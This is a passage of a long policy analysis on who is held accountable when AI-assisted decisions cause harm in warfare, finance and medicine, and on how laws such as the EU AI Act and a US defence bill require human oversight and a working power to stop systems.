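Iran would struggle to find such a court. After the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, Iran sued the US at the International Court of Justice. The two countries settled in 1996, and the US agreed to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families without admitting legal liability. Iran had based its case on a friendship treaty that the US has since ended and on aviation treaties that wouldn't cover a school.

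Past American mistakes suggest that internal discipline is more likely than a trial. In 1999 an outdated map contributed to the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and the CIA later dismissed one officer and reprimanded six people. The military disciplined 16 people over its 2015 attack on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, but brought no criminal charges. It punished nobody for the 2021 drone strike in Kabul that killed ten civilians.

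### Treating software as a subordinate

In *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, Scharf and Bazzy (2026) propose that courts treat targeting software as a commander's "digital subordinate". Most war crimes require purpose or knowledge, but commanders can be liable for their subordinates' crimes if they should have known about them. Their proposal would apply that lower standard to commanders who use AI.

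Scharf and Bazzy start from a commander's three duties: to train subordinates, intervene to prevent violations, and discipline those responsible. For software, training means designing, testing and updating the system so that it complies with the law of war. Intervening would presumably mean overriding or halting the system, and discipline might mean withdrawing it. Developers, procurement officers and operators could also count as commanders. Scharf and Bazzy would add a form of accessory liability for people who knowingly rely on AI in ways that make unlawful outcomes more likely.

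Under this approach, a commander at Minab could be liable for using Maven without finding out whether it flagged old records, even if nobody proved that the commander knew about the school.

The main difficulty is that software can't commit a crime, because it has no criminal intent. Command responsibility requires a crime by someone else, so a court would have to drop that requirement or invent a substitute. The Rome Statute also requires judges to interpret crimes strictly and not to extend them by analogy. Scharf and Bazzy hope that judges can adapt the existing doctrine, but at the ICC that would probably require amending the treaty.

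It is even harder to treat developers as commanders. Anthropic can't see the Pentagon's prompts or shut down Claude Gov, so it has nothing like a commander's control over a strike. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts told the Los Angeles Times that the government is primarily responsible for the quality of the data in Maven, although users often come to expect more than a contract promises. A developer who hides a known fault may deserve punishment, but hiding a fault is not much like commanding troops.

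The proposal also adds less than it appears to in one of its own examples. In late 2023 Israel used an experimental AI tool to locate the Hamas commander Ibrahim Biari from his phone calls. Officers approved a strike despite internal warnings that it would destroy several apartment buildings, and more than 125 civilians died. Because the officers reportedly knew about the likely damage, prosecutors could ask whether the expected civilian harm was clearly excessive without relying on the idea of a digital subordinate.

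A legislature could get much of the benefit more simply by making it an offence to approve an attack after a grossly negligent failure to verify the target. That would cover commanders whether they relied on software or a paper list.

### Whether AI makes the gap larger

The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller doubts that AI creates a special accountability problem. In a 2023 article, he argued that human soldiers also leave an accountability gap, because a soldier who kills civilians by mistake doesn't commit a war crime. On his view, autonomous weapons are a concern only if they leave a larger gap than human soldiers do.

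In *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, Bo (2025) agrees that an accountability gap already exists, but not that it is inevitable. She also rejects the comparison between humans and autonomous weapons, because armed forces mostly combine AI with human decisions. One mistake can involve training data, software and several officers, so it is hard to classify it as a human or a machine error, let alone compare how often each occurs.

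At Minab, planners with a paper list and the same database could have made the same mistake, and criminal law would have treated them much the same, which supports Heller. But his comparison leaves out the number of strikes. If AI lets a headquarters approve three times as many targets at the same error rate, there will be three times as many mistaken strikes that no court can punish, even though the accountability gap for each strike is no larger.

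AI may also make convictions harder by dividing knowledge among more people. For example, one person knows the data is old, another knows how the software uses it, and a third approves the target. Bo adds that investigators may struggle to reconstruct how an AI system reached its recommendation. She thinks the choice of data can itself be a violation, because planners can configure such systems to flag old information and request newer images.

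### Penalties for firms and their managers

Financial regulators avoid most of these problems by penalising the organisation. They could fine Knight and Citigroup for inadequate controls without proving that anyone intended to disrupt a market or deciding which employee was most to blame. Inadequate controls are themselves a breach, so a regulator can act even if a firm loses nothing.

Britain also has rules for pursuing individuals. After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators found it hard to hold executives responsible for failures that many people had contributed to. The Senior Managers regime began with banks in 2016 and covered most other financial firms by the end of 2019. It requires each senior manager to have a written statement of responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, a regulator can penalise the manager, but it must prove that they didn't take the steps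 that could reasonably be expected of someone in their position. An earlier version would have made managers prove that they had acted reasonably, but Parliament removed that requirement before it took effect.

No senior manager role is specific to AI. The FCA stated in its 2024 *AI Update* that a firm's use of AI falls within the existing roles. At larger firms, the chief operations officer typically answers for technology and the chief risk officer for risk controls. People who approve or monitor trading algorithms usually rank below that level, but their firm must certify each year that they are fit for the job.

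Suppose a bank's AI agent loses $200 million on trades that nobody can explain. A regulator would ask what limits the head of trading had set, what tests they had seen, and whether someone could halt the agent. The head of trading couldn't escape a penalty simply by saying that the model was unpredictable. The Senior Managers regime largely avoids Matthias's objection that nobody controls a learning machine, because regulators judge decisions that the manager did control.

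Regulators have seldom used these powers. The closest precedent for AI is a failed computer migration at the bank TSB in April 2018, which left many customers unable to use their accounts. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million in 2022. The following year the PRA fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 because he had not taken reasonable steps to ensure that the bank supervised its main supplier properly. Abarca had too easily accepted the supplier's assurances that it was ready. A hospital executive could make the same mistake with the supplier of a diagnostic tool.

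Two other cases had nothing to do with technology. Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, paid a £642,430 fine in 2018 for trying to identify a whistleblower, and the FCA fined Kristo Käärmann of Wise £350,000 in 2024 for not telling it about a tax penalty. No public decision appears to have penalised a senior manager over an AI system.

The small number of cases could mean that the threat works, or that individual cases are too slow and difficult to bring. Abarca's case took five years from the failure to the fine. In January 2026 Parliament's Treasury Committee asked the FCA to explain by the end of the year how much assurance senior managers need before their firms use AI. Clearer expectations would help managers and make it easier to prove that a manager had ignored them.

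### Negligence and the standard of care

A patient who sues a doctor for negligence must prove that the doctor's treatment fell below the standard of care and caused an injury. In England, treatment generally meets the standard if a responsible body of medical opinion would support it and that opinion is logical. American tests vary by state, but most rely heavily on expert evidence about what competent doctors do.

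Price, Gerke and Cohen worked out what this means for AI advice in a 2019 article in JAMA, *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*. When a patient is harmed, the likely results are:

| AI's recommendation | The doctor follows it | The doctor rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| Standard care | Probably not liable | Probably liable |
| Non-standard care | Probably liable | Probably not liable |

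A doctor's best legal protection is to provide standard care, whatever the software recommends. This discourages doctors from following good advice that departs from normal practice. That could change if using AI becomes part of the standard of care, because doctors would then need a good reason to ignore it.

Juries may not apply the law exactly. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reports an experiment in which about 2,000 American adults judged a doctor who had harmed a patient with the wrong dose of a drug. Participants judged the doctor more favourably for providing standard care and for following the AI. Accepting the AI's advice to provide standard care therefore protected the doctor, but rejecting its advice to provide unusual care gave no similar protection.

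In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Bernstein and colleagues asked 1,334 people to judge a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer. The cases differed only in what the participants read about AI:

| What participants read | Sided with the patient: brain bleed | Sided with the patient: lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist did not use AI | 56% | 65% |
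| AI also missed the problem | 50% | 64% |
| AI also missed it, and participants saw how often it misses problems | 34% | 56% |
| AI found the problem | 73% | 79% |
| AI found it, and participants saw how often it raises false alarms | 49% | 73% |

In the brain-bleed case, the share of people who sided with the patient was 17 percentage points higher when the radiologist rejected a correct AI finding than when no AI was used. When the AI made the same mistake as the radiologist, the share was only 6 points lower than without AI, a difference that could be due to chance. A radiologist who wants to avoid lawsuits therefore has a reason to accept the software's positive findings, even doubtful ones, so some patients will have unnecessary tests.

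The false-alarm rate made a large difference in the brain-bleed case, perhaps because it helped participants see why a careful radiologist might ignore the software. In a later experiment by Bernstein's group, about 75% of participants sided with the patient when the radiologist had looked at the scan only once, after seeing the AI's finding, compared with about 53% when the radiologist had also examined it beforehand. A hospital could reduce its doctors' legal risk by requiring them to examine scans both before and after seeing the AI's finding, though this takes longer.

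The participants in these experiments read short summaries and answered alone, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses and argue with each other. Most claims also never reach a jury. The experiments are therefore better evidence of what doctors have reason to fear than of how often they would lose in court.

### Hospitals and suppliers

Patients can often sue the hospital as well. A hospital is usually liable for its employees' negligence, although many American doctors are independent contractors rather than employees. It can also be negligent itself if it buys an unsuitable tool, fails to train staff or ignores a warning. In the emergency-room case, where the purchasing office never passed on the supplier's warning, the patient would have a much stronger claim against the hospital than against the doctor.

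Courts have set few precedents for injuries involving AI. In a 2024 article in the New England Journal of Medicine, Mello and Guha found only about 50 American court decisions on physical injuries involving software, and many of those did not involve modern AI. Patients who sued suppliers struggled to identify a specific design fault and show that a safer design was possible.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes such claims easier. It applies to products that suppliers put on the market after 9 December 2026, and it expressly covers software, including AI that runs on the supplier's own servers. An injured person must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but not that the supplier was careless.

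A court can order the supplier to disclose evidence, and can presume that the product was defective if the supplier refuses. If technical complexity makes the case excessively difficult to prove, the patient may need to show only that a defect, or its causal link to the injury, is likely.

The directive would help the patient in the earlier example of a sepsis alert that started to miss infections after an update. The supplier remains liable for defects its updates introduce, and its contract with the hospital can't limit what it owes the patient. A doctor's failure to notice the problem wouldn't reduce that amount either, though the supplier might recover some of it from the hospital.

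The patient still has to show a defect, which can be hard with software that is expected to make some mistakes. If a skin-cancer detector has an expected accuracy of 94%, one missed cancer doesn't prove that it is less safe than people are entitled to expect. A higher error rate for one group of patients would be stronger evidence of a defect. The directive also excludes purely financial losses, so it wouldn't cover losses from a bad trade or the cost of care that an insurer refused to pay for.

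A July 2026 proposal in *Nature* would assign liability by the size of AI's role. On that principle, a doctor who uses software only to check a diagnosis would keep most of the liability. The supplier would take on more if the software made the decision, as Doctronic's software would in the final phase of its Utah pilot. This is appealing because it links liability to control and would discourage suppliers from selling a nearly autonomous system while leaving all the risk with doctors.

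But the size of a system's role isn't always clear. Cigna's doctors formally made every decision, and reportedly spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. If liability followed the formal role, a supplier could reduce its share by adding an approval button. A court would need to know how much time and information the reviewer had, and whether they were free to disagree. Software can also play a large part in a decision without being at fault, for example when it works correctly but a nurse enters the wrong blood pressure.

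### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator can take the blame despite having had little control over the failure. In her analogy, the operator shields the technology and the organisation behind it from blame, as a car's crumple zone shields the people inside from the force of a crash. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after the autopilot disconnected and left confused pilots to fly the aircraft. Public accounts focused more on the pilots' errors than on how automation had shaped their situation.

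The cases in war and finance fit her theory less well than one might expect. The Patriot inquiries did not place the blame on the crews, and financial regulators penalised Citigroup and Knight rather than the trader who dismissed the warnings or the technician who missed a server. Because their rules were about controls, the regulators focused less on individual employees.

No operator has been blamed for what happened at Minab, nor, publicly, has anyone else. A prosecution for dereliction could still make a junior analyst the "crumple zone", the person who takes the blame for wider failures. It is easier to prove that an analyst failed to update a particular record than that a general planned an assault too quickly, because the analyst's duty is more specific. Evidence about the bypassed alerts would make it harder to blame only the analyst.

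Of the three fields, medicine most clearly places responsibility on the individual who uses the system. Suppliers' contracts have made clinicians responsible for catching software errors, and mock jurors judged a radiologist more harshly for disagreeing with an AI that turned out to be right. In the United States, a malpractice payment made on behalf of a named doctor goes into a national database that hospitals check before they hire, even if a hospital or its insurer paid the money.

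Operators can still be at fault under Elish's theory, because some have the time and information to prevent the harm. The Citigroup trader, for example, could have read the total on the last screen. The theory better describes the emergency doctor who approved thirty scans in a minute because her manager had given her no time to check them.

### Where the gap is widest

The accountability gap is widest in war. Guilt for a war crime depends on what an individual knew, and AI-assisted targeting can divide that knowledge among so many people that none of them knows enough to be guilty. Responsibility is also divided in finance and medicine, but there a regulator can fine the firm and a patient can sue the hospital. No regulator can fine the Pentagon for a bad target database, and American law bars claims against the government that arise from combat.

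The military also controls most of the evidence and decides whether to bring charges for dereliction. Citigroup's regulators published an account two years after its mistake that gave the times of individual alerts and clicks, but nine months after Minab, the public still doesn't know who dismissed the alerts. A criminal conviction should require serious fault, because soldiers have to act on poor information and shouldn't be imprisoned for every honest mistake. But an outside body should still be able to demand an explanation from the military and impose a penalty on it.

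In medicine, the widest accountability gap is in insurance coverage. Patients with employer health plans can usually recover only the benefit the plan should have paid, even if the delay made them much sicker, because federal law blocks most other claims. Unlike the families in Minab, though, these patients can go to a court that has the power to order the plan to pay.

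## Laws that would require a working power to stop

A court can order an insurer to pay for one patient's care, but the order doesn't give reviewers more time for the next case. The European Union's 2024 AI Act tries to make organisations provide working oversight before anyone is hurt. The US Congress is considering similar rules for the armed forces.

### What Articles 14 and 26 require

Most of the Act's duties apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. *Article 14*, the European Commission's official online text, requires a supplier to design such a system so that people can "effectively" oversee it while it is in use. The supplier can build safeguards into the system, specify safeguards for the deployer to put in place, or do both.

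Article 14(4) lists five things the overseer must be able to do. For a nurse who uses a program that ranks emergency patients by urgency, they would work as follows:

- **Understand the system.** The nurse must know what the program does badly, such as missing thin bleeds in older patients, and be able to notice when it malfunctions.
- **Stay alert to automation bias.** The nurse must be able to keep this tendency in mind while using the program.
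- **Interpret the output.** The nurse must be able to tell what a score of 3 means, and what it doesn't.
- **Override.** The nurse must be able to disregard or reverse a score, or decide not to use the program, "in any particular situation".
- **Stop the system.** A stop button or similar procedure must bring the program to a halt in a safe state. In an emergency room, that presumably means a return to the nurses' own ranking and not an empty queue.

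The clause on automation bias is probably the weakest, because awareness of the bias doesn't prevent it, as the trained doctors in Pakistan showed. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the law concentrates on suppliers and so does too little about how design and context cause the bias. A supplier can put a warning on the nurse's screen but doesn't decide how many patients the nurse sees. The clause will also be hard to enforce, because a regulator can't easily establish what a nurse was aware of.

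The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer, in this case the hospital, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If the hospital has reason to think that the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and tell the supplier and the regulator without undue delay. The hospital decides which of its employees can order the suspension.

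Together, the two articles cover the five conditions for a working stop unevenly:

| Condition | What the Act requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | The overseer can override an output and stop the system | Whether colleagues act on the decision |
| Information | The overseer understands the system and its output, and has training | What the overseer knows about the individual case |
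| Time | Nothing explicit, though "effectively" and "support" imply some | Any minimum |
| Ground | The deployer must suspend a system that may present a risk | When an overseer should override a single output |
| Protection | Nothing | Whether a manager can punish an override |

The Act doesn't require protection for people who override a system. It doesn't mention time either, but a regulator could reasonably argue that a nurse with five seconds per patient can't oversee anything effectively. It would be harder to argue that "authority" includes protection, because a hospital can give nurses the formal power to override and then cut the shifts of those who use it. The Act does extend EU whistleblower protection to people who report breaches of it, but a nurse who overrides a score isn't reporting a breach.

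The Act has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. The deployer generally can't act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. Article 14 doesn't require a second person for other uses, such as triage.

### What the Act covers in medicine, finance and war

The Act's list of high-risk uses, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III*, includes emergency triage systems. A sepsis alert for patients already on a ward isn't obviously triage, but it would still be high-risk if it counts as a medical device that needs an outside assessment before sale.

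The list covers insurers' software only in part. It includes risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, but that doesn't clearly cover a decision to stop paying for nursing home care. It also includes systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for healthcare. A European version of nH Predict might therefore be high-risk in a public scheme but not in a private one.

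In finance, the Act's list of high-risk systems covers credit scores but not trading algorithms, which are still subject to the hard limits in the trading rules. A bank that uses a high-risk system can meet the Act's monitoring duty by following the financial rules on internal governance.

The Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Poland is an EU member, but the version of Maven it agreed to buy in November falls outside the Act as long as only its armed forces use it.

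### The dates after the Digital Omnibus

None of these duties on high-risk systems applies yet. Many were due to start on 2 August 2026, but a week earlier the European Union postponed them in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The EU's reasons were that technical standards weren't ready and that member states had been slow to set up the authorities that will enforce the rules.

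| High-risk systems | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as emergency triage | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Many older systems may never have to comply. The rules will apply to a system on the market before the start date only if its design later changes significantly. According to the Omnibus, a supplier that has lawfully sold even one unit by then can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements. The exemption also covers deployers, so a private hospital that uses the model would have no duties under Article 26 for it. However, older systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, and these could include systems used in many public hospitals.

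Suppliers therefore have a reason to start selling before the deadline and to avoid major redesigns afterwards, even ones that would make the system safer or easier to stop.

The Omnibus also weakened a general duty to ensure staff understand AI. Organisations must now take measures to support their staff's knowledge of AI, but they don't have to guarantee anyone reaches a particular level. Overseers of high-risk systems will still need training under Article 26.

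### The US defence bill for 2027

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence policy bill on 10 June 2026. According to Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, it would write into law the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", which the Pentagon already uses in Directive 3000.09 without defining it. The draft goes some way towards explaining the phrase. Systems would have to:

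- allow operators to supervise them, and give those operators adequate monitoring data
- include a way to intervene or end the operation
- include a fail-safe that lets people take manual control
- keep records of the data and logic behind the selection of targets

The draft would also make the directive's senior review of autonomous weapons a legal requirement, so a defence secretary could no longer abolish it by rewriting the directive. The Pentagon's testing office would check that systems work under realistic conditions, although the administration has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds. Another section would ban using AI to decide to launch a nuclear weapon, but not using it to choose nuclear targets.

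The committee wants a central repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. This could help an analyst who notices several outdated targets, because one report might not persuade a commander to halt the software but 50 similar ones from different units might. Its usefulness depends largely on what counts as a failure. At Minab, Maven apparently displayed the record it had been given, so an officer could have classed the strike as a data error and left it out of the repository.

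The draft covers military AI as well as autonomous weapons, and its requirement to record how targets were selected would suit Maven well. How the final text defines the systems it covers will determine whether decision support is included. Even if it is, a way to end the operation would have added little at Minab, where commanders could already reject any target. Better monitoring data might have helped more if it had shown how old each record was.

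The House committee's shorter version tells the Pentagon to consider many of the same issues when it updates the directive, but lets it decide the details. Congress does not appear to have passed a joint text yet, so the Senate's provisions could still change or be dropped.

### The Geneva decision and the US-China statements

On 21 November 2026, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons, after 13 years of discussion. Experts have two years to draft a text, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). The governments did not decide whether the text will be legally binding. The US had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

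The decision doesn't cover decision-support systems such as Maven, which leave the attack to people. The experts could still require states to check the intelligence behind a target in a way that affects both kinds of system, but the decision doesn't oblige them to.

President Trump and President Xi also discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that the two countries needed "joint guardrails" but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). China said in its account that AI should remain "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks.

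Bessent's version is broad enough to cover decision support, because an officer who approves a target from Maven's list is making a military decision with AI. But it would require very little of that officer, and the Minab strike would have complied with it.

### Whether oversight rules protect bad systems

Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, thinks rules that require human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he argued that they assume people can oversee algorithms, although the evidence suggests that people often can't. A government agency can then justify adopting a flawed algorithm by saying that a person will check it, and blame that person when something goes wrong. Green called this a loophole that lets agencies "shirk accountability for any harms that result".

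Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, extend the criticism to companies that advertise a "human in the loop". They compare this to greenwashing, in which a company exaggerates how environmentally friendly it is. "Human in the loop" made sense for remotely controlled machines, whose operators received sensor data and sent back commands. When the phrase is applied to a triage score or an insurance denial, a buyer can't tell from it what the reviewer can see, whether the system waits for approval, or whether an objection changes anything.

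A nominal reviewer can also deprive people of legal rights. The EU's data protection law gives people certain protections against decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so an organisation may try to avoid those protections by having a person sign the decisions. The EU's highest court made this harder in 2023, when it ruled that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it.

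Wilson and colleagues also cite a review of more than a hundred studies, by Vaccaro and others. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, and the losses were in tasks that involved making decisions. When the AI was better than the people, adding a person reduced accuracy. Because software keeps improving, this is a serious problem for any law that relies on human reviewers. But an average counts every mistake equally, so a reviewer who introduces several small errors and prevents one strike on a school makes the average worse while doing more good than harm.

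Defenders of the AI Act can reply that it requires effective oversight, so a supplier that gives the overseer no real power breaks the law. According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026), the Commission's draft guidelines similarly don't let a supplier take a system out of the high-risk class by adding a person who can't overturn its output in practice.

This answer is good on paper, but a regulator can check that a hospital appointed and trained an overseer much more easily than it can check whether the overseer catches errors. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that companies asked about human oversight tend to produce an organisational chart and assume that is enough. If regulators accept such charts as evidence of oversight, Green's criticism will apply to the AI Act too.

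Others accept that people often can't react in time and propose planning oversight in advance. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) argues that this can help satisfy Article 14 where an AI agent acts too quickly for anyone to intervene. A trading firm's hard limits work this way, because people set them without time pressure and software applies them. The paper acknowledges that planning ahead raises the question of who should be responsible for it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats oversight primarily as a matter of organisational design and suggests matching it to the stakes. An organisation might monitor routine decisions but require a person to make those that exceed a certain value or affect vulnerable people.

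Green would instead shift the burden of proof to the agency. It would have to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that its staff can do the oversight it proposes, and submit the justification and the evidence to public review. A hospital could produce some of that evidence by planting known errors in an algorithm's output and counting how many its nurses correct. If they correct only 15 out of 100, the hospital shouldn't present the nurses as its main safeguard. Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 requires such a test.

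The criticism is a strong reason not to trust a system just because somebody signs off its output, but a much weaker reason to remove that person. Adam Hart had no clear authority to refuse the fluids, yet his presence still made his patient safer. Green's test would show which people are reviewers in name only, and a hospital could then give them more time or stop relying on them.

### Whether larger penalties improve oversight

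If regulators can't see whether oversight is real, a contract might reveal it. Bauer, who runs a compliance consultancy, models this idea mathematically. Suppose a company sells scan reports that AI drafts and radiologists check, and the hospital can't tell whether the radiologists still catch errors. The company could promise to pay a large sum for every serious error that gets through. Only a company with capable radiologists could afford that promise.

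The payment has to be larger than the loss because the hospital won't be able to prove every failure:

minimum payment = loss ÷ share of failures the hospital can prove

If each failure costs $100,000 and the hospital can prove 51% of them, the payment must be about $196,000. Bauer assumes that the hospital can prove a smaller share when the reviewers use the same underlying AI model as the system they check.

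There are two limits on the payment. A promise to pay more than the company owns or is insured for isn't believable, so increasing it beyond that point proves nothing. Courts may also refuse to enforce it. American courts generally limit agreed damages to a reasonable estimate of the loss, while English courts can allow more if the payment protects a "legitimate interest". Bauer assumes that English courts would count real human oversight as such an interest, but only in cases where the promise is large enough to prove something. What courts will enforce then depends on what companies and customers already expect them to enforce:

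next expected multiple = 1 + 3 × share of cases in which the current multiple is large enough

The multiple is the enforceable payment divided by the loss. The 3 is Bauer's estimate for England, based on a case in which the courts upheld a default interest rate four times the standard one. Bauer's figures give these results:

| Multiple people expect now | Share of cases in which it is large enough | Next expected multiple |
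|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 1.00 |
| 1.5 | 1% | 1.03 |
| 2.0 | 46% | 2.38 |
| 4.0 | 100% | 4.00 |

The tipping point is about 1.77. If people expect a lower multiple, the actual multiple falls to 1 and the promises no longer prove anything. If they expect a higher one, it rises to 4. A long enough loss of insurance could push the market below the tipping point, and in the model, restoring insurance would not by itself repair the damage.

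The main danger in this model is that enforceable payments are too small for customers to tell from them whether oversight is real. The model's weakest assumption is the legal one, because Bauer knows of no court that has accepted human oversight as a legitimate interest. Bauer based the model's numbers on a few legal sources and an assumed mix of cases, rather than estimating them from data. Companies might avoid the limit on enforceable payments by writing them as price adjustments. A computer has checked part of the mathematics, but that check can't show whether judges would behave as the model assumes.

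A different model gives a reason to worry about large penalties. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) studies two AI models in training, one that solves tasks and one that audits the answers, and finds that a larger penalty for the solver leads the auditor to check less often. Economists call this the paradox of penalties. In a simplified version with people, a supplier saves $1 million by not testing an update and pays a penalty if the hospital finds out. The supplier is deterred once:

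chance of a check × penalty = $1 million

The hospital has to check 20% of updates if the penalty is $5 million, but only 10% if it is $10 million, so the higher penalty saves the hospital money. The supplier still skips tests just as often, because in the model that rate depends only on what a check costs the hospital and what the hospital gains by catching a fault.

This result assumes that both sides know all the costs and respond to them perfectly. In laboratory experiments cited by the paper, larger penalties did reduce checking, but they also deterred offenders more than the theory predicts. Checking declines gradually as fines rise, so neither model has a threshold above which oversight suddenly gets worse. A regulator that raises fines could limit the problem by also requiring hospitals to check a minimum share of updates.

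## Records, independent officers and protection for the person who stops

A hospital can check a share of its supplier's updates only if it keeps the right records and assigns someone to read them. It will also learn more from its staff if they can reject an output without fear of punishment. Organisations can do all of this without a new law, and some industries have done parts of it for years.

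### What a log has to hold

In the emergency-room case, the log showed only that the doctor had approved the queue. To find out why a patient waited for hours, an investigator would need to know much more:

| Entry in the log | What it could reveal |
|---|---|
| The score, and the version of the software that produced it | Whether an update caused the error |
| The data behind the score, and the age of each item | Whether anyone had entered the patient's blood thinners |
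| The warnings on the screen, and who dismissed them | Whether the doctor knew that the software misses thin bleeds |
| When the reviewer opened the case and when they approved it | Whether they had two seconds or two minutes |
| Who accepted or changed the score, and their reason | Whom to question |

The review times in the log matter most when reviewers are overloaded. If a doctor approved thirty scans in sixty seconds, she averaged two seconds per scan, and an inquiry should question the manager who set her workload. The log can also overstate how long she spent on a case, because it can stay open on her screen while she treats somebody else.

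Citigroup had records like these, so regulators could time individual clicks. A case from Iraq shows what happens without such records. In February 2024 the US struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Schuyler Moore, then Central Command's chief technology officer, told Bloomberg that machine learning had helped to identify targets. The US later accepted that the strikes had killed one civilian. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) identified him as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student.

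When Airwars, which tracks civilian casualties, and The Independent asked whether AI had contributed to the error, a military spokesperson said there was no indication that anyone had used it, then said the military had "no way of knowing whether this strike is one of the 85" that Moore had described. The second statement makes the first almost worthless, because finding no sign of AI means little if nobody recorded its use. It concerns only one strike, however, so it doesn't prove that the military can never trace the use of AI. Airwars has read hundreds of the military's civilian-harm assessments and found that they had not examined the technology used to choose targets.

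The US already has part of a solution. In 2025 the head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images, said the agency had created a standard label for AI-generated intelligence. If staff copied that label into the target folder and the record of the strike, the question about al-Rawi's death would be easy to answer.

Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA has proposed that the Pentagon's annual report on civilian casualties state whether AI was involved, according to Military Times. Section 1057 of a defence policy act requires the report but doesn't require it to mention AI. Readers would soon learn little from a yes or no, since Maven supported almost all American strikes in Iran. The report would be more useful if it described what the software did in each case and how people checked it.

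Even a complete log may not show why a model made a recommendation. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, told the same hearing that small changes in the input can produce very different outputs, and that investigators may struggle to reconstruct those outputs. Investigators can still learn a lot from what people saw and did. The review of the 2021 Kabul drone strike, an example given in the online defence magazine War on the Rocks, reconstructed what the analysts had seen and assumed.

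Logs are usually cheap to store, but somebody has to keep them long enough and read them. Article 26 of the AI Act will require deployers of high-risk systems to keep logs for at least six months, which is short for medicine because patients often have years to sue. The Act sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification.

### Officers who don't gain from speed

The person who reads the log shouldn't be someone whose results improve when the software runs faster. Two American bank regulators, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, addressed this in their *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011). It asked banks to subject their models to "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can get a model changed.

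Under the guidance, effective challenge depended on incentives, competence and influence. Banks were expected to separate challengers from developers, pay them in a way that encouraged criticism, and give them explicit authority and support from senior management. The guidance also expected someone to have the authority to restrict a model's use. It warned against relying on a model's users to challenge it, because people rarely question a result that benefits them. For example, an insurance manager with a target for short stays has little reason to query a program that predicts them.

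Separate reviewers can still give in to pressure. In January 2012 JPMorgan's reviewers approved a new model that halved the measured risk of a trading portfolio, which later lost about $6.2 billion. The bank's inquiry found that the trading unit had pushed for quick approval, and that the reviewers may have overlooked flaws as a result.

In April 2026 regulators replaced the 2011 document with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*. It keeps the idea of effective challenge, which still requires challengers with expertise, independence and enough standing to get changes made. But it says that the quality of a review depends on its rigour, not on how the bank organises its risk staff, which makes it easier to justify keeping reviewers close to the business. Regulators will not criticise a bank solely for ignoring the guidance, but they can still act against unsafe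 practices.

The new guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks must therefore decide for themselves how to challenge the systems they understand least. In the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the regulators said they would soon ask for information about banks' use of AI, but they don't appear to have done so yet. The guidance also excludes software that simply follows fixed rules, so it wouldn't cover a bank's equivalent of Knight's order router.

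England's National Health Service gives a similar job to clinicians. Its standards require both the supplier of health software and the organisation that deploys it to appoint a clinical safety officer, who must be a registered clinician with knowledge of risk management. The officer oversees a log of the ways the software could hurt patients and a written case that it is safe enough to use. In a radiology example from Gaube and colleagues, these officers also watch for drift.

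A clinical safety officer can understand both the software's faults and how they affect patients. But the hospital appoints and pays the officer, and its managers usually keep the power to halt a system. An officer who warns them about a popular tool may need as much protection as a nurse who overrides it.

### How the Pentagon lost its civilian-harm staff

An organisation can easily weaken its independent staff, as happened with the Pentagon's civilian-harm specialists. A 2022 plan set out 133 actions, including training for red teams, which are independent groups that look for mistakes such as a wrongly identified target. According to a May review by the DoD Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon had mostly met seven of the plan's 11 objectives by February 2025.

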